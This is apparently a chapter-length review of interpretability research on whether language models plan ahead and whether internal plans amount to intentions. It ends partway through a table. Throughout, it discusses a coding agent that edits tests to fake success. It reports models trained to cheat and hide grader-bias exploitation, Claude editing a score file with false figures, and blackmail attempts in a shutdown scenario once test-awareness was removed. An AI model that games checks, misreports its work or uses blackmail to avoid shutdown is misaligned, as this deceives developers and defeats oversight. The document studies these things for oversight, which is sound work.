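Failing a check is weaker evidence against planning than passing it is evidence for planning. A change at the line break may have little effect because the model can still get the rhyme directly from the end of the first line. *What's the plan?* (2026) suggests this happens in some models. The plan may also involve features that the researchers' tools don't capture.

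Another difficulty with the coding agent is that no single word in its log corresponds to "rabbit". Its supposed goal is a state of affairs, such as twelve passing tests or a developer who thinks the bug is gone. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting the trace from a direction in the activations that represents a whole action, such as refusing a request, but few researchers have tried this. To apply it to the agent, researchers would first have to find a direction that represents editing the tests. They could then trace what activated it and check whether a representation of the passing tests had influenced the steps before the edit.

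## How far ahead models have been found to plan

Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently chose "rabbit" six words before writing it. Researchers outside Anthropic can't inspect Claude's activations, so they have looked for similar plans in open models, whose weights anyone can download. Their conclusions seem to conflict. One group calls planning "a universal mechanism", another writes that it is "not universal", and a third found that only one of 14 models used the rhyme information available at the line break. The groups tested different models, changed the activations in different places, and set different standards for planning.

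Most of the models belong to Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen families. Their names usually include their size, so Qwen3-14B has about 14 billion weights, also called parameters.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

The shortest plans reach just past the next word. Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen3 models beginnings such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". All five usually wrote "a" where "a" was right. Only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, wrote "an" in more than 80% of cases that called for it, and the two smallest always wrote "a". Smaller models sometimes computed what should come later but didn't make the earlier word agree with it. In a prompt where four of five dogs had left, they could compute that one remained, but wrote "there are 1 dog".

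The researchers then changed the features for the later word. When a model had correctly written "an", switching off its "accountant" features made "an" less likely. When it had wrongly written "a", multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying random features didn't have this effect. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a", probably because a model that writes "a" by default needs to look ahead only when the default is wrong.

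A model might produce "an accountant" without planning if it had learned the phrase as a single unit. Hanna and Ameisen argue against this explanation because the larger models also choose "is" to fit the upcoming "1" in the sentence about dogs, and "is 1" is much less likely to be a unit.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues found preparation of this kind in all 23 open models they tested, the smallest of which had a billion parameters. They steered each model at the question mark, for example from the answer "eye" towards the answer "heart". The answers changed, and the models also wrote "an" less often and "a" more often before the noun. This is compatible with the failures of the small Qwen models, because a plan can make an article more likely without making it likely enough for the model to write it.

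### Planning a rhyme

Maar and colleagues also looked for planning in couplets. They averaged each model's activations at the end of first lines for each of ten rhyme sounds. They then subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick" from the average for lines that rhyme with "pain", and added the resulting direction to the activations at a single token. All the models except those worst at rhyming then rhymed with the new sound about as often as they normally rhymed with the original one.

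Maar and colleagues tested whether the earlier words in a line prepared for its rhyme. They deleted the couplet's first line and the last word of its second, then had the models finish fragments such as "And stood for years, enduring every". Even with nothing left to rhyme with, every model supplied a word with the original rhyme sound, such as "trick", more often than chance would predict. Lines written while a model was steered toward a different rhyme sound led to that sound almost as often as normal lines led to theirs. On this evidence, Maar and colleagues call planning universal.

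The deletion test is good evidence of some preparation, but it doesn't show how early the preparation starts. The steering doesn't show this either, because in most models it worked well only at the last word of the first line. Giving "brick" the activations of a word that rhymes with "pain" is much like ending the first line with that word instead. A model that chose a rhyme only near the end of the second line, based on the end of the first, would still use the new sound.

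Gemma 2 9B seems to prepare for a rhyme mostly in the last few words of a line. Maar and colleagues traced most of the steering effect to two attention heads, parts of the network that copy information from earlier tokens. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the writing of the second, but they usually influenced the model's words only towards the end. In one couplet, steering changed "enduring every trick" to "enduring sun and rain", so the preparation covered two or three words.

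Hanna and Ameisen found a similar process in the larger Qwen models. Late in the second line of a couplet, features that represent being near the end of a line of poetry become active and cause the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from the end of the first line. Qwen3-14B normally rhymed about 60% of its couplets. When the researchers changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the model rhymed with the new sound about 40% of the time, but its new lines did not lead up to that sound any better than its original lines had.

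There were hints of more extensive planning. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a particular word, such as "night", was active before the model wrote a phrase like "in the night". Steering with such features while models continued children's stories sometimes produced the whole phrase, more often in larger models.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B the first line about the carrot, and it answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They define a model as planning only if it has a feature that favours a particular later word. Suppressing that feature early must also change the next word, change at least one word in between and remove the later word. No feature met these conditions. The features that favoured "habit" had an effect only just before Gemma wrote it. These features seem to have combined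 the first line's sound with the idea of compulsion in "had to grab it". Gemma therefore improvised the rhyme, whereas Claude had considered "habit" in advance.

### Where the rhyme is kept

Ma and Rui tested which token a model gets its rhyme from while it writes by patching a different rhyme into 14 models, in all layers at once. Patching at the last word of the first line switched 75% of Llama-3.1-70B's second lines and 76% of Qwen3-32B's to the other rhyme. Patching at the line break switched 67% of Gemma-3-27B's second lines, but no more than 7% of any other model's.

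In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme information moves from the last word to the line break about halfway through the 62 layers, mostly through five attention heads. Replacing what those heads copied from the last word redirected 57% of the lines, nearly as many as replacing everything at the line break in the most effective single layer. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from only five pairs of prompts. But steering gave similar results, and Maar and colleagues could also steer Gemma-3-27B at the line break. The only other model they could steer strongly this way was Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

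Ma and Rui measured only whether the final rhyme changed, so their result shows where Gemma-3-27B stores the rhyme but not how early it starts preparing for it. A model could move the rhyme sound to the line break and not use it until the last word, in which case it would not have planned the line.

Claude Opus 4.6 also seems to plan its rhyme at the line break. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a second model to describe Opus's activations in words, and a third to turn such descriptions back into activations. At the line break after "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then turned both versions into activations and steered Opus with the difference. "Mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. Some of the lines were strange, such as "that of a mouse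 in a house of a cat", which suggests that the change had not given Opus a complete alternative plan.

An apparent replication of the Claude result in small models turned out not to be one. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one poem, the third line ended in "about" and the fourth began "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed Gemma's features for words like "out" and injected a feature for "around" at each token in turn. The probability of "around" stayed at about one in 20 million for every token except the last, where it jumped to 46%.

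In the Claude experiment, too, a change worked at only one position, but that position was the line break. A change just before the rhyme can work even if the model is improvising. Jacopin reported in a July 2026 correction that the same change had no effect at the line break in either model. The result therefore shows that the choice can be changed at one position, but not that the model made it in advance.

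### Why the verdicts differ

| Study | Models | How and where it changed activations | What counted as planning | Result for couplets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features, at the line break and elsewhere | A word chosen early that shapes the words before it | Plans, with planned-word features in about half the poems examined |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Features, wherever one favoured a later word | A feature for a particular word that also changes the next word and one in between | Improvises |
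| *What's the plan?* | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Average differences, at the last word or the line break | Steering changes the rhyme, and lines lead to their rhyme more often than chance | All plan |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Features, at the end of the first line | A representation that causes the rhyme and makes the line lead up to it | Forward planning, little backward planning |
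| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Patching, at the last word and the line break | Changing the line break changes the rhyme | Only Gemma-3-27B |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Features, at every token | A change that works at one position only | Works just before the rhyme, not at the line break |

Much of the conflict is about whether to call the same behaviour planning. A model that retrieves the rhyme sound late and uses it to choose its last three words passes the deletion test, so Maar and colleagues say it plans. It fails Ma and Rui's test if it retrieves the sound from the last word of the first line, and it fails Nainani and colleagues' test unless it has a feature for a particular word.

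Hanna and Ameisen's test of preparation was also harder to pass than the deletion test. They kept steering while the model finished each line, which may have helped it find the new rhyme after any line. That would hide a small advantage of the lines written for the new rhyme. When they stopped steering, the models used the original rhyme after about 60% of the steered lines and nearly all of the unsteered ones. The difference might be a sign of preparation, but they had selected couplets that the models had rhymed successfully, so the second figure was bound to be high.

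The tools explain some of the negative results. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding rhyme features missed some, so their changes may have left part of a plan intact. Patching replaces everything at a token, so Ma and Rui's negative results at the line break are harder to dismiss. The same tool can also succeed at one token and fail at another. Jacopin steered Gemma 2 2B with average differences just before the rhyme and never got the intended word, while Maar and colleagues succeeded with them at the end of the first line.

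Even Claude prepared less of its line than the word "planning" might lead readers to expect. When researchers suppressed "rabbit", it still began the line with "His hunger was" and changed only the ending, to "a powerful habit". Claude did already represent a particular word at the line break, whereas most of the open models seem to carry forward a sound and choose the word later.

### Planning in code

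Nainani and colleagues also studied 60 short Python exercises that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B had solved. By their definition, the model planned in 13 and improvised in 11. They did not classify the rest as either, for example because the later word was already in the prompt or because suppressing a feature produced nonsense.

In one exercise, the model had to write a program that sorted pairs by their second value. Python counts from zero, so the code had to refer to that value as "x[1]". A feature for "1" helped produce a comma eight tokens before the "1". When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. In another exercise, suppressing a feature for the "2" in a formula made the model switch to a different, incorrect method.

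These plans cover a fragment of a program. The sorting command is also very common, so the model may have learned it more or less as a unit, which is the same objection raised to "an accountant".

### The next paragraph

*Parascopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) looks further ahead, at what a model's activations contain about a paragraph it has not yet written. It decodes the activations of Llama-3.2-3B at the break between two paragraphs in two ways. The first method copies the activations into a fresh run of the model with an almost empty prompt and lets it write. The second trains a simple map from the activations to a summary vector, which another model turns into text.

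Researchers scored text decoded from a model's activations by its similarity to the real next paragraph. The two decoding methods scored 0.43 and 0.55, compared with 0.20 for text written without the activations. When the model was shown the first five tokens of the real paragraph, its text scored 0.50, so the activations held about as much information as those five tokens. The activations conveyed the paragraph's subject better than its details. An attempt to decode an outline of a whole document from the activations at its start recovered little beyond the general subject.

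The information also appeared late. In Gemma 2 9B, similarity to the next paragraph's topic averaged 0.12 while the model was finishing the previous paragraph, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 just after it. Pochinkov and colleagues call this model relatively myopic. They count decodable information as planning without testing whether the model uses it, so these modest figures are an upper limit on the planning they found, though a better decoder might find more.

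### Moves in games and on a grid

Networks trained to play games gave earlier evidence of looking ahead. According to Nainani and colleagues, Jenner and colleagues found that the chess network Leela Chess Zero represents good moves up to three turns ahead, counting both players' turns. Bush and colleagues found that a network trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, represents the series of pushes it needs. These results show that networks can learn to plan. They don't show that language models do, because looking ahead helps a network win these games more often but gives a language model no such direct benefit when it learns to predict text.

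The agent that crossed a grid towards a goal square is a closer comparison, since it runs on the language model GPT-OSS-20B. For *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, researchers trained a small decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves from the model's activations. The decoder had to predict all ten at once, because if it had predicted them one at a time, it could have produced a sensible route itself by continuing from its earlier predictions.

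Before the agent wrote any reasoning, the decoder got the next move right 41.5% of the time and the next five moves all right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get 25% and 0.1%. After the reasoning, the decoder got the next move right 66.5% of the time but did worse on sequences of five or more moves. The accuracy of the decoded map of the grid also fell, from about 75% to 60%. The agent seems to represent a rough route before reasoning and mainly its next step afterward.

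Random guessing is a weak comparison, because routes on a grid often repeat the same move. A decoder given only the fact that the goal was far to the right could do much better than chance. Patching didn't show that the agent was following a stored route either. Changing a single layer at the tokens where the researchers had decoded the route had no effect. Changing all layers at once did affect the agent's moves, but only at the tokens that described the grid, where the agent reads its surroundings, or at those just before the move, where it chooses a direction. These two places are much like the two ends of the couplet in the small models.

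### Hidden steps towards an answer

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tests how many steps a model can work out without writing anything down. Its puzzle is like a map of several roads leading out of a town, each passing through the same number of villages. The model is told which places are connected and which village lies at the end of one road, and has to name the first village on that road. All the roads look alike from the town, so the model has to trace the right one back from its end.

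A tiny network trained from scratch learned to look at most three steps ahead. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five after training on the puzzle. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from March 2026, reached seven with its written reasoning switched off and only a few examples to learn from. These figures are generous because a model counted as reaching a depth if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of roads in the puzzle. Models taught to write out the steps solved 20-step puzzles, the longest tested, after very little training.

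Models seem to be limited by how hard the method is to discover in training. Models trained on five-step puzzles could also solve some with eight steps, although they learned nothing when trained directly on eight-step puzzles. In an earlier study, small networks that practised on easy and hard puzzles together reached at least 15 steps. With the right practice, a model might therefore plan further ahead in its activations than these tests suggest.

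In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that write out their reasoning plan further ahead than the text shows. They tried to predict the final answer from the model's activations at each point in the chain of thought, across 12 kinds of task. One task was to say whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list. On this task, the accuracy of the predictions stayed near chance until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%. On easier questions, the activations sometimes contained a rough guess at the answer from the beginning.

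They conclude that models have a "myopic horizon". The counting task supports only part of that conclusion, because making a plan doesn't require knowing its result. Someone can plan to count every coin in a jar without knowing how many there are. The probes show that the model had not worked out the answer before it wrote the steps, but it may already have chosen a method for finding it.

### What size and training change

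Larger models generally plan further ahead. Qwen3 models began to use "an" reliably only at 14 billion parameters. In Gemma-3, Ma and Rui found that a probe predicted the rhyme better at the line break than at the next token, by 11 percentage points in the smallest model and 38 in the largest. Size isn't the only factor, though, since steering at the line break works in Gemma 2 9B but not in the larger Llama-3.1-70B.

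Training models to follow instructions also seems to help. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on their measures of planning than base versions, which lack this training. In the 24 exercises that Nainani and colleagues could classify, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B improvised in 11 and planned in 13. The base version solved all 11 of the first group but only 7 of the second. This may be partly because the second group was harder. But the base version often planned too, sometimes for the wrong thing. In one exercise, it was preparing both the correct "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula, and it found the correct formula when the researchers suppressed the minus sign. Instruction training may therefore improve a model's choice of plan more than its ability to plan.

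Reward training could have a larger effect on planning. While a model is learning to predict human text, choosing the wrong article ("a" or "an") has little effect on its later predictions, because the next token it sees is always the one the human wrote. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training a model on its own attempts encourages planning more, since the model has to continue from its own mistakes. Wu and colleagues' experiment with sines showed that ordinary training can also teach a network to prepare for later outputs, so the two kinds of training would differ in degree.

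There is little direct evidence for this suggestion so far. Xu, Yu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters by reward on the same tasks, and it was one of the models they called myopic. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) tracked the features of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters during reward training on noughts and crosses. The models became better at exploiting what was already in the prompt, rather than at reasoning beyond it. Models this small may not be able to learn much planning under any kind of training.

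### Plans for a day's work

The open models in these experiments are far smaller than the models behind the agents in use in December 2026. Those agents often finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and none of these studies traced a plan for such a job through a model's activations. The results on more capable models concern a couplet in Claude Opus 4.6 and a puzzle in GPT-5.4, so they don't show how much a current agent can plan without writing the plan down.

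Most of the planning for a long task happens in text, where each pass through the network can use the text that earlier passes produced. In the puzzle with the roads, models that couldn't trace eight steps in one pass could trace 20 when they wrote the steps out.

Steps in the puzzle don't correspond directly to steps in a coding job. But a plan to make the work look finished by getting three tests to pass is short enough that a model might work it out in a single forward pass.

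## Whether a plan found inside a model is an intention

Suppose researchers found a representation of twelve passing tests inside the coding agent, and it was active before the edit and shaped the steps leading up to it. This would be a plan in the same sense as Claude's "rabbit". It might still not be an intention, because an intention also settles what the agent will do.

In his paper *Intention-like representations in language models?*, Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, compares plans found inside a model with intentions. According to the abstract on his PhilPeople page, language models have representations that resemble intentions in many respects but differ from human intentions in important ways.

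### Five tests and two candidates

Williams uses five properties that philosophers associate with intentions. He explains them in AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#26 Iwan Williams*:

- Directive function: a belief that there is beer in the fridge is supposed to fit the fridge, while an intention to put beer there is supposed to change it.
- Distant outcomes: a person can intend to click their fingers now, or to retire decades from now.
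- Abstract content: someone who intends to get a well-paid job can leave open which job, and when.
- Commitment: an intention selects one option among rivals and resists reconsideration.
- Planning: someone who intends to go on holiday next summer has to buy tickets at some point, and has a reason to turn down whatever clashes with the trip.

The last two properties come largely from Bratman's theory. Williams doesn't offer the list as a definition. A state could have only some of these properties, and he thinks it may then be more informative to say which ones it has than to insist on a yes or no answer about whether it is an intention.

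He applies the tests to two kinds of representation. The first is the function vector, which Eric Todd and colleagues found by studying how models pick up a task from examples. Given "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a language model continues with "down", although nobody has told it to write opposites. As Friedman and Duede explain, the researchers looked for the attention heads that mattered most to success at such a task. They averaged each head's output over many examples and added up the averages:

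v = Σₕ āₕ

Here āₕ is the average output of head h, and the sum v is the function vector for that task. When the researchers added the vector for opposites to a model given only the word "common", the model wrote "rare". Other vectors made it translate English words into Spanish or name the capitals of countries.

Williams's second candidate is the output feature, which makes a model more likely to write a particular word. The "rabbit" feature at the line break is an example.

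### What the candidates have in common with intentions

Both candidates seem to have a directive function, because activating them makes the model do something. But philosophers disagree about what a function is. On one account, a thing's function is whatever part it plays in a larger system. On another, the thing must also exist because it plays that part. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because they make a thumping noise, so on the second account only the pumping is a function.

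On the second account, how a language model was trained matters. If a model has only learned to predict human text, its "rabbit" feature may exist because it helped with prediction, and the feature's effect on what the model writes may be a by-product. Reward training, which the models behind coding agents usually receive, could instead select a feature because of what it made the model write.

Williams also questions whether representations that are active while a model reads its prompt are intentions. The model isn't writing anything yet, so a function vector at that stage may only represent the task that the examples in the prompt demonstrate.

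Both candidates pass the next two tests to some degree. They can concern words at least ten tokens away, which distinguishes them from an impulse to write the next word, though this is a much shorter range than that of a human plan such as saving for retirement. They can also be abstract, since "rare" and "down" both fit the vector for opposites, in the way that many different jobs would satisfy someone who wants to be well paid.

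### Rivals and fallbacks

Williams thinks the candidates do worst on commitment. At the end of the line about the carrot, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" are active, and he thinks both influence the words that follow. The model also gives more than one word some probability of coming last, so it might write "rabbit" on most runs and "habit" on a few. An intention would have settled which word to write. Williams suspects that this lack of commitment is common to these networks, which always have many features active at once and may do well enough by favoring an outcome without settling on it.

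The range of probabilities is the weaker part of this argument, since always taking the most probable word would remove the variation without changing anything at the line break. The influence of "habit" on the earlier words matters more, but the line Claude wrote shows little of it, because "like a" leads to "rabbit" much better than to "habit".

Whether the model plans is less clear. Friedman and Duede report that Williams also found this test "trickier", because the representations constrain one another without fully excluding alternatives. On the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, Williams calls the case for planning fairly strong, because a feature for rhyming with "it" seems to activate features for words with that rhyme, much as an end leads a person to think of means. These assessments are compatible if planning has two parts, since the couplet provides some evidence that ends call up means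 but little that a chosen end filters out its rivals.

Friedman and Duede reply that people who have made up their minds also keep backup plans. Someone who intends to travel by train may book a hotel near the bus station in case of a strike. They have planned for the possibility of taking the bus, but they intend to take the train as firmly as before. Friedman and Duede suggest that Claude may be doing something similar when it keeps a second rhyme available.

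This reply weakens Williams's argument but doesn't show that Claude is committed to "rabbit". A fallback is compatible with the main plan because it applies only if that plan fails, but two features being active together doesn't show that one is a fallback. Researchers could test whether "habit" is a fallback or a rival by slightly strengthening its feature. A fallback should change the line only in ways that leave "rabbit" just as easy to reach, while a rival should shift the wording towards "habit" even where that makes "rabbit" fit worse.

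A couplet is also a poor test of whether a commitment lasts. The line is over in a few words, and nothing happens that would give Claude a reason to reconsider. Researchers did replace "rabbit" with "green", but changing a plan from outside doesn't show that it was unstable.

### What behaviour can't show

Friedman and Duede object more generally to this way of looking for intentions. Researchers list what a mental state is supposed to do, find something inside the network that does it, and conclude that the network has that mental state. But several different mental states may fit the same list.

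Their clearest example is the difference between believing a claim and accepting it. People sometimes accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it, as a lawyer might accept that a client is innocent while preparing the defence. Both states affect what the person does and should be fairly coherent, so a probe might not distinguish them. But acceptance depends on what is at stake, while belief should depend only on the evidence. To tell them apart, an observer has to change the stakes and the evidence and see whether the state changes in response.

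Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to study behaviour across many settings, varying a model's training, standing instructions, prompts and tools, and how much of the earlier conversation it receives. They compare this to research on weakly electric fish. Scientists had mapped in detail how the fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. They had to watch the fish catch prey to learn that such signals are mainly for communication, and that prey produce much narrower ones. When they used narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

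Internal evidence can't identify an intention by itself. A model's representation of editing the tests could be part of an intention, the trigger of a habit, or a recipe it has recalled but not adopted. Locking the test file and observing what the agent does helps to decide between these.

But behaviour across many settings mainly shows what an agent tends to do. It may not show what guided the agent on a particular task. For example, the two ways of writing the line about the rabbit produce the same text. Behaviour also doesn't easily distinguish a mistaken belief from a lack of interest in the goal. The decoded map of the grid in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* helped distinguish them.

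Testing the model in more settings also doesn't help if it recognises each one as a test and behaves strategically, a risk that Friedman and Duede acknowledge. Researchers with access to the model's activations can try to remove this recognition.

### Reading the words a model is poised to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this at Anthropic with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer of the network, the lens estimates how a small change in the activations would affect what the model writes, either immediately or later in the text. It uses the average effect over a thousand prompts:

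J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

To read a particular set of activations, the researchers then compute:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ) )

The symbols have these meanings:

- h_ℓ,t stands for the activations at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ for those at the last layer, at the same token or a later one.
- The fraction is the rate at which the second set changes when the first does. E is the average over prompts and pairs of tokens.
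- W_U is the part of the model that turns its last activations into a score for every possible token.
- "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities.

The result is a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to output in a suitable context. Activations might lead to a word in one text for reasons peculiar to that text, so averaging over a thousand prompts is needed to show the general tendency.

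These words can be part of reasoning that the model doesn't write down. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider". The researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, swaps like this produced the answer that fit the new word 70% of the time.

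The lens also showed a planned rhyme. After "The soldier marched into the night", it showed "fight" at the start of the second line, which Claude ended with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended with "the morning light". The replacement also changed the word before the rhyme, from "coming" to "morning", so this is another case of backward planning.

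Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes a small amount of information available to many processes in the brain. An intention would need to be similarly available, since it has to guide many different steps. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the insides of language models, reports in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that he reproduced the core results on an open Qwen model. He expects the lens to be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses, and to produce many false positives.

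### Words that are present but unused

A word can appear in the lens without affecting what the model is doing. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish and found "Spanish" in the lens whatever task they set. When they replaced it with "French", Claude said the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But when they asked Claude to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

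Even an apparent objection may have no effect on what a model does. The researchers asked Claude to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They wrote the start of its answer so that it chose the option it liked less. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet Claude went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases.

*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) found a similar gap in six models from four families. The models represented what the sender of a message was trying to achieve, even when the message didn't state it, but their replies often addressed only the literal words. Steering could make them act on what they had represented. The represented intention was the sender's, so finding a representation of an intention in a model doesn't show that the model has that intention.

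### "Trick" and "reward"

Gurnee and colleagues used the lens on two models that researchers had deliberately given bad aims. Researchers trained one on invented documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning on such tasks. It learned to cheat on many of them and began to misbehave in other situations too. The paper's introduction describes the model as disposed to write malicious code.

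Gurnee and colleagues gave this model 40 ordinary coding requests, including one for a program that checks credit card numbers. They made its answer begin with "I" and read the lens at that word. In a comparison model without the bad training, the lens showed words like "code" and "request". In the model that cheats, it showed "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick". The researchers call this a representation of deceptive intent.

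The second model had learned that the graders used in training have certain biases, such as preferring recipes that include chocolate. It was trained to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" when a user asked for a banana bread recipe, and again when a user asked for 17 times 23. For a comparison model without the hidden aim, the lens showed neither word on any prompt.

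In their contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache describe such words as signs of "deception and malicious intent" that would otherwise be invisible. They take findings like these as clear indicators that the model has access to a space for covert deliberation.

The experiments suggest a more cautious interpretation. In the first model, reading the documents about cheating was enough to make words like "trick" prominent, before the reward training in which the model learned to cheat. The reward training made these words more prominent, and later safety training made them less prominent without removing them.

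The requests also gave the models little to plan for. The program for checking credit cards came with no tests to cheat on, and a bias about chocolate was irrelevant to a multiplication. If the words represented an aim, it was probably a standing aim rather than a plan for that request. They might equally be part of how the model represents itself. In the first model, the signal was strongest at the word "I" and weaker over the words the model chose for itself, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the disposition may be tied to the model's identity. The model may represent this disposition even when it isn't planning to act on it, just as a person can think "I'm a liar" while telling the truth.

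### Intention, recognition or description

Similar words seem to have had different roles in the Claude models the researchers audited. In one case, an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results, and the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" as Claude read them and recognised someone else's trick.

In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected a wrong result from a tool without telling the user. The lens had shown "hiding" as Claude called the tool, before it received the wrong result and had anything to hide. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the instructions, which had presented tool calls as private, so the word described the situation Claude was in.

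A third case resembles the example of the coding agent. Someone asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the file that held the score. The lens showed "realistic" in the sentence where Claude decided to make the edit, and "manipulation" while it typed the false figures. "Realistic" is the better evidence of an intention to mislead, because false figures need to look realistic only if somebody is supposed to believe them. "Manipulation" could just be an accurate label for what Claude was doing.

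The lens can't settle such cases because it lists words without the relations between them. "Trick", "user" and "assistant" could appear together whether the assistant was tricking the user or the user was tricking the assistant. A word can also appear because the model was told to avoid what it refers to. When the researchers told models to ignore a topic while copying a sentence, the topic appeared in the lens more often than when they hadn't mentioned it. Similarly, "trick" could appear because the coding agent's instructions warned against tricks.

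### What removing the words changed

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario in which it learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before Claude replied, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". In 180 runs, Claude never attempted blackmail.

The researchers then removed the patterns for "fake", "fictional" and related words. Claude wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. In most of the others, it still refused on ethical grounds. Recognising the test had therefore been only one of the reasons for its good behaviour.

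In another experiment, researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write about its principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then tested it on a set of unfinished coding jobs without asking it to reflect. Its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means presenting an invented bug as real. Removing ethical words such as "honestly" from its activations raised the score to 0.22. Doing the same to the model without this training made no difference.

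These results show that the words can affect behaviour, but a word can do that without representing an aim. "Fake" and "fictional" expressed an assessment of the scenario, and removing them changed what Claude did, much as changing a person's beliefs might change what they do. If removing "trick" changed how often a model cheats, that could also be because the word expressed an assessment. The paper's case studies of the two models with bad aims report what the lens showed, but not the effect of removing "trick" or "reward".

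### An experiment on "trick"

A better experiment would give the coding agent two ways to make the tests pass without fixing the program. The agent could edit the test file or the script that runs the tests. The instructions would state that the developer will read all changes to one of these files, chosen at random for each run. An agent that intends to mislead the developer should tend to edit the other file.

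The researchers would then remove "trick", "secretly" and similar words from the agent's activations and run the jobs again. With the words still removed, they would also ask the agent whether particular changes would mislead the developer.

| What "trick" represents | Which file the agent edits after the removal | Whether it can say which changes would mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An intention to trick the developer | Either file, about equally often | Yes |
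| Recognition that a change would be a trick | The unread file as often as before, or more often if the recognition had restrained it | Less reliably |
| A description of the situation, such as a warning in the instructions | The same file as before | Yes |

If the removal affects both the choice and the answers, the experiment hasn't separated intention from recognition, because an agent that can't tell which change would mislead can't choose it for that purpose. If the removal has no effect, that would also be hard to interpret. Nanda points out that the lens only approximates the model's own representations, so removing a word's pattern may leave part of the concept in place. As a control, the researchers should remove the patterns of unrelated words that are just as active.

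Even the result in the first row could come from a brief impulse to hide the change. To test for commitment, the researchers could lock the unread file after the agent starts editing it. If the agent looks for another change that the developer won't notice, and stops looking when the researchers remove "trick", the representation plays much of the role that Bratman assigns to an intention.

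## What the verdict changes for oversight

A developer who finds three edited tests has to respond before anyone has run the experiments that would explain the edits. Whatever the explanation, the developer has to restore the correct dates in the test file. But the developer also has to predict what the agent will do next and choose a repair that lasts, and both depend on whether the agent made a mistake, followed a habit or acted on an intention.

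### When the usual route is blocked

Locking the test file stops the agent's habit of editing it, but probably won't stop an agent that intends the tests to pass from trying another way, so the developer should also watch the script that runs the tests.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) tested how an agent responds to obstacles by asking it to build a small web server with a login system. Over 50 trials, they introduced missing software, file permission errors, network port conflicts and a corrupted configuration, in varying order and severity. The agent hardly ever just repeated a failed command. It tried other methods, sometimes in another programming language, and never switched to a different task, even when it gave up. It succeeded most often when all four obstacles were present, apparently because small fixes wouldn't work and it had to start again with a new approach.

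Gervais and Nay point out that courts treat this kind of persistence as evidence of purpose. Persistence is weaker evidence of an intention in Bratman's sense, because coding agents probably encounter such errors often in training and could have learned a separate habit for each. The user had also assigned the goal, so we can learn little from the result about unwanted aims.

The persistence that makes an agent useful can also cause an incident. An agent that works around every permission error will look resourceful when the error comes from a configuration mistake, but it will break a rule when someone restricted access to keep the agent out.

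### Matching the repair to the cause

| What led to the edits | Repair that fits | What goes wrong with a different repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unclear instructions | State that the tests are correct and that the agent must not change them | Retraining is expensive and leaves the instructions unclear |
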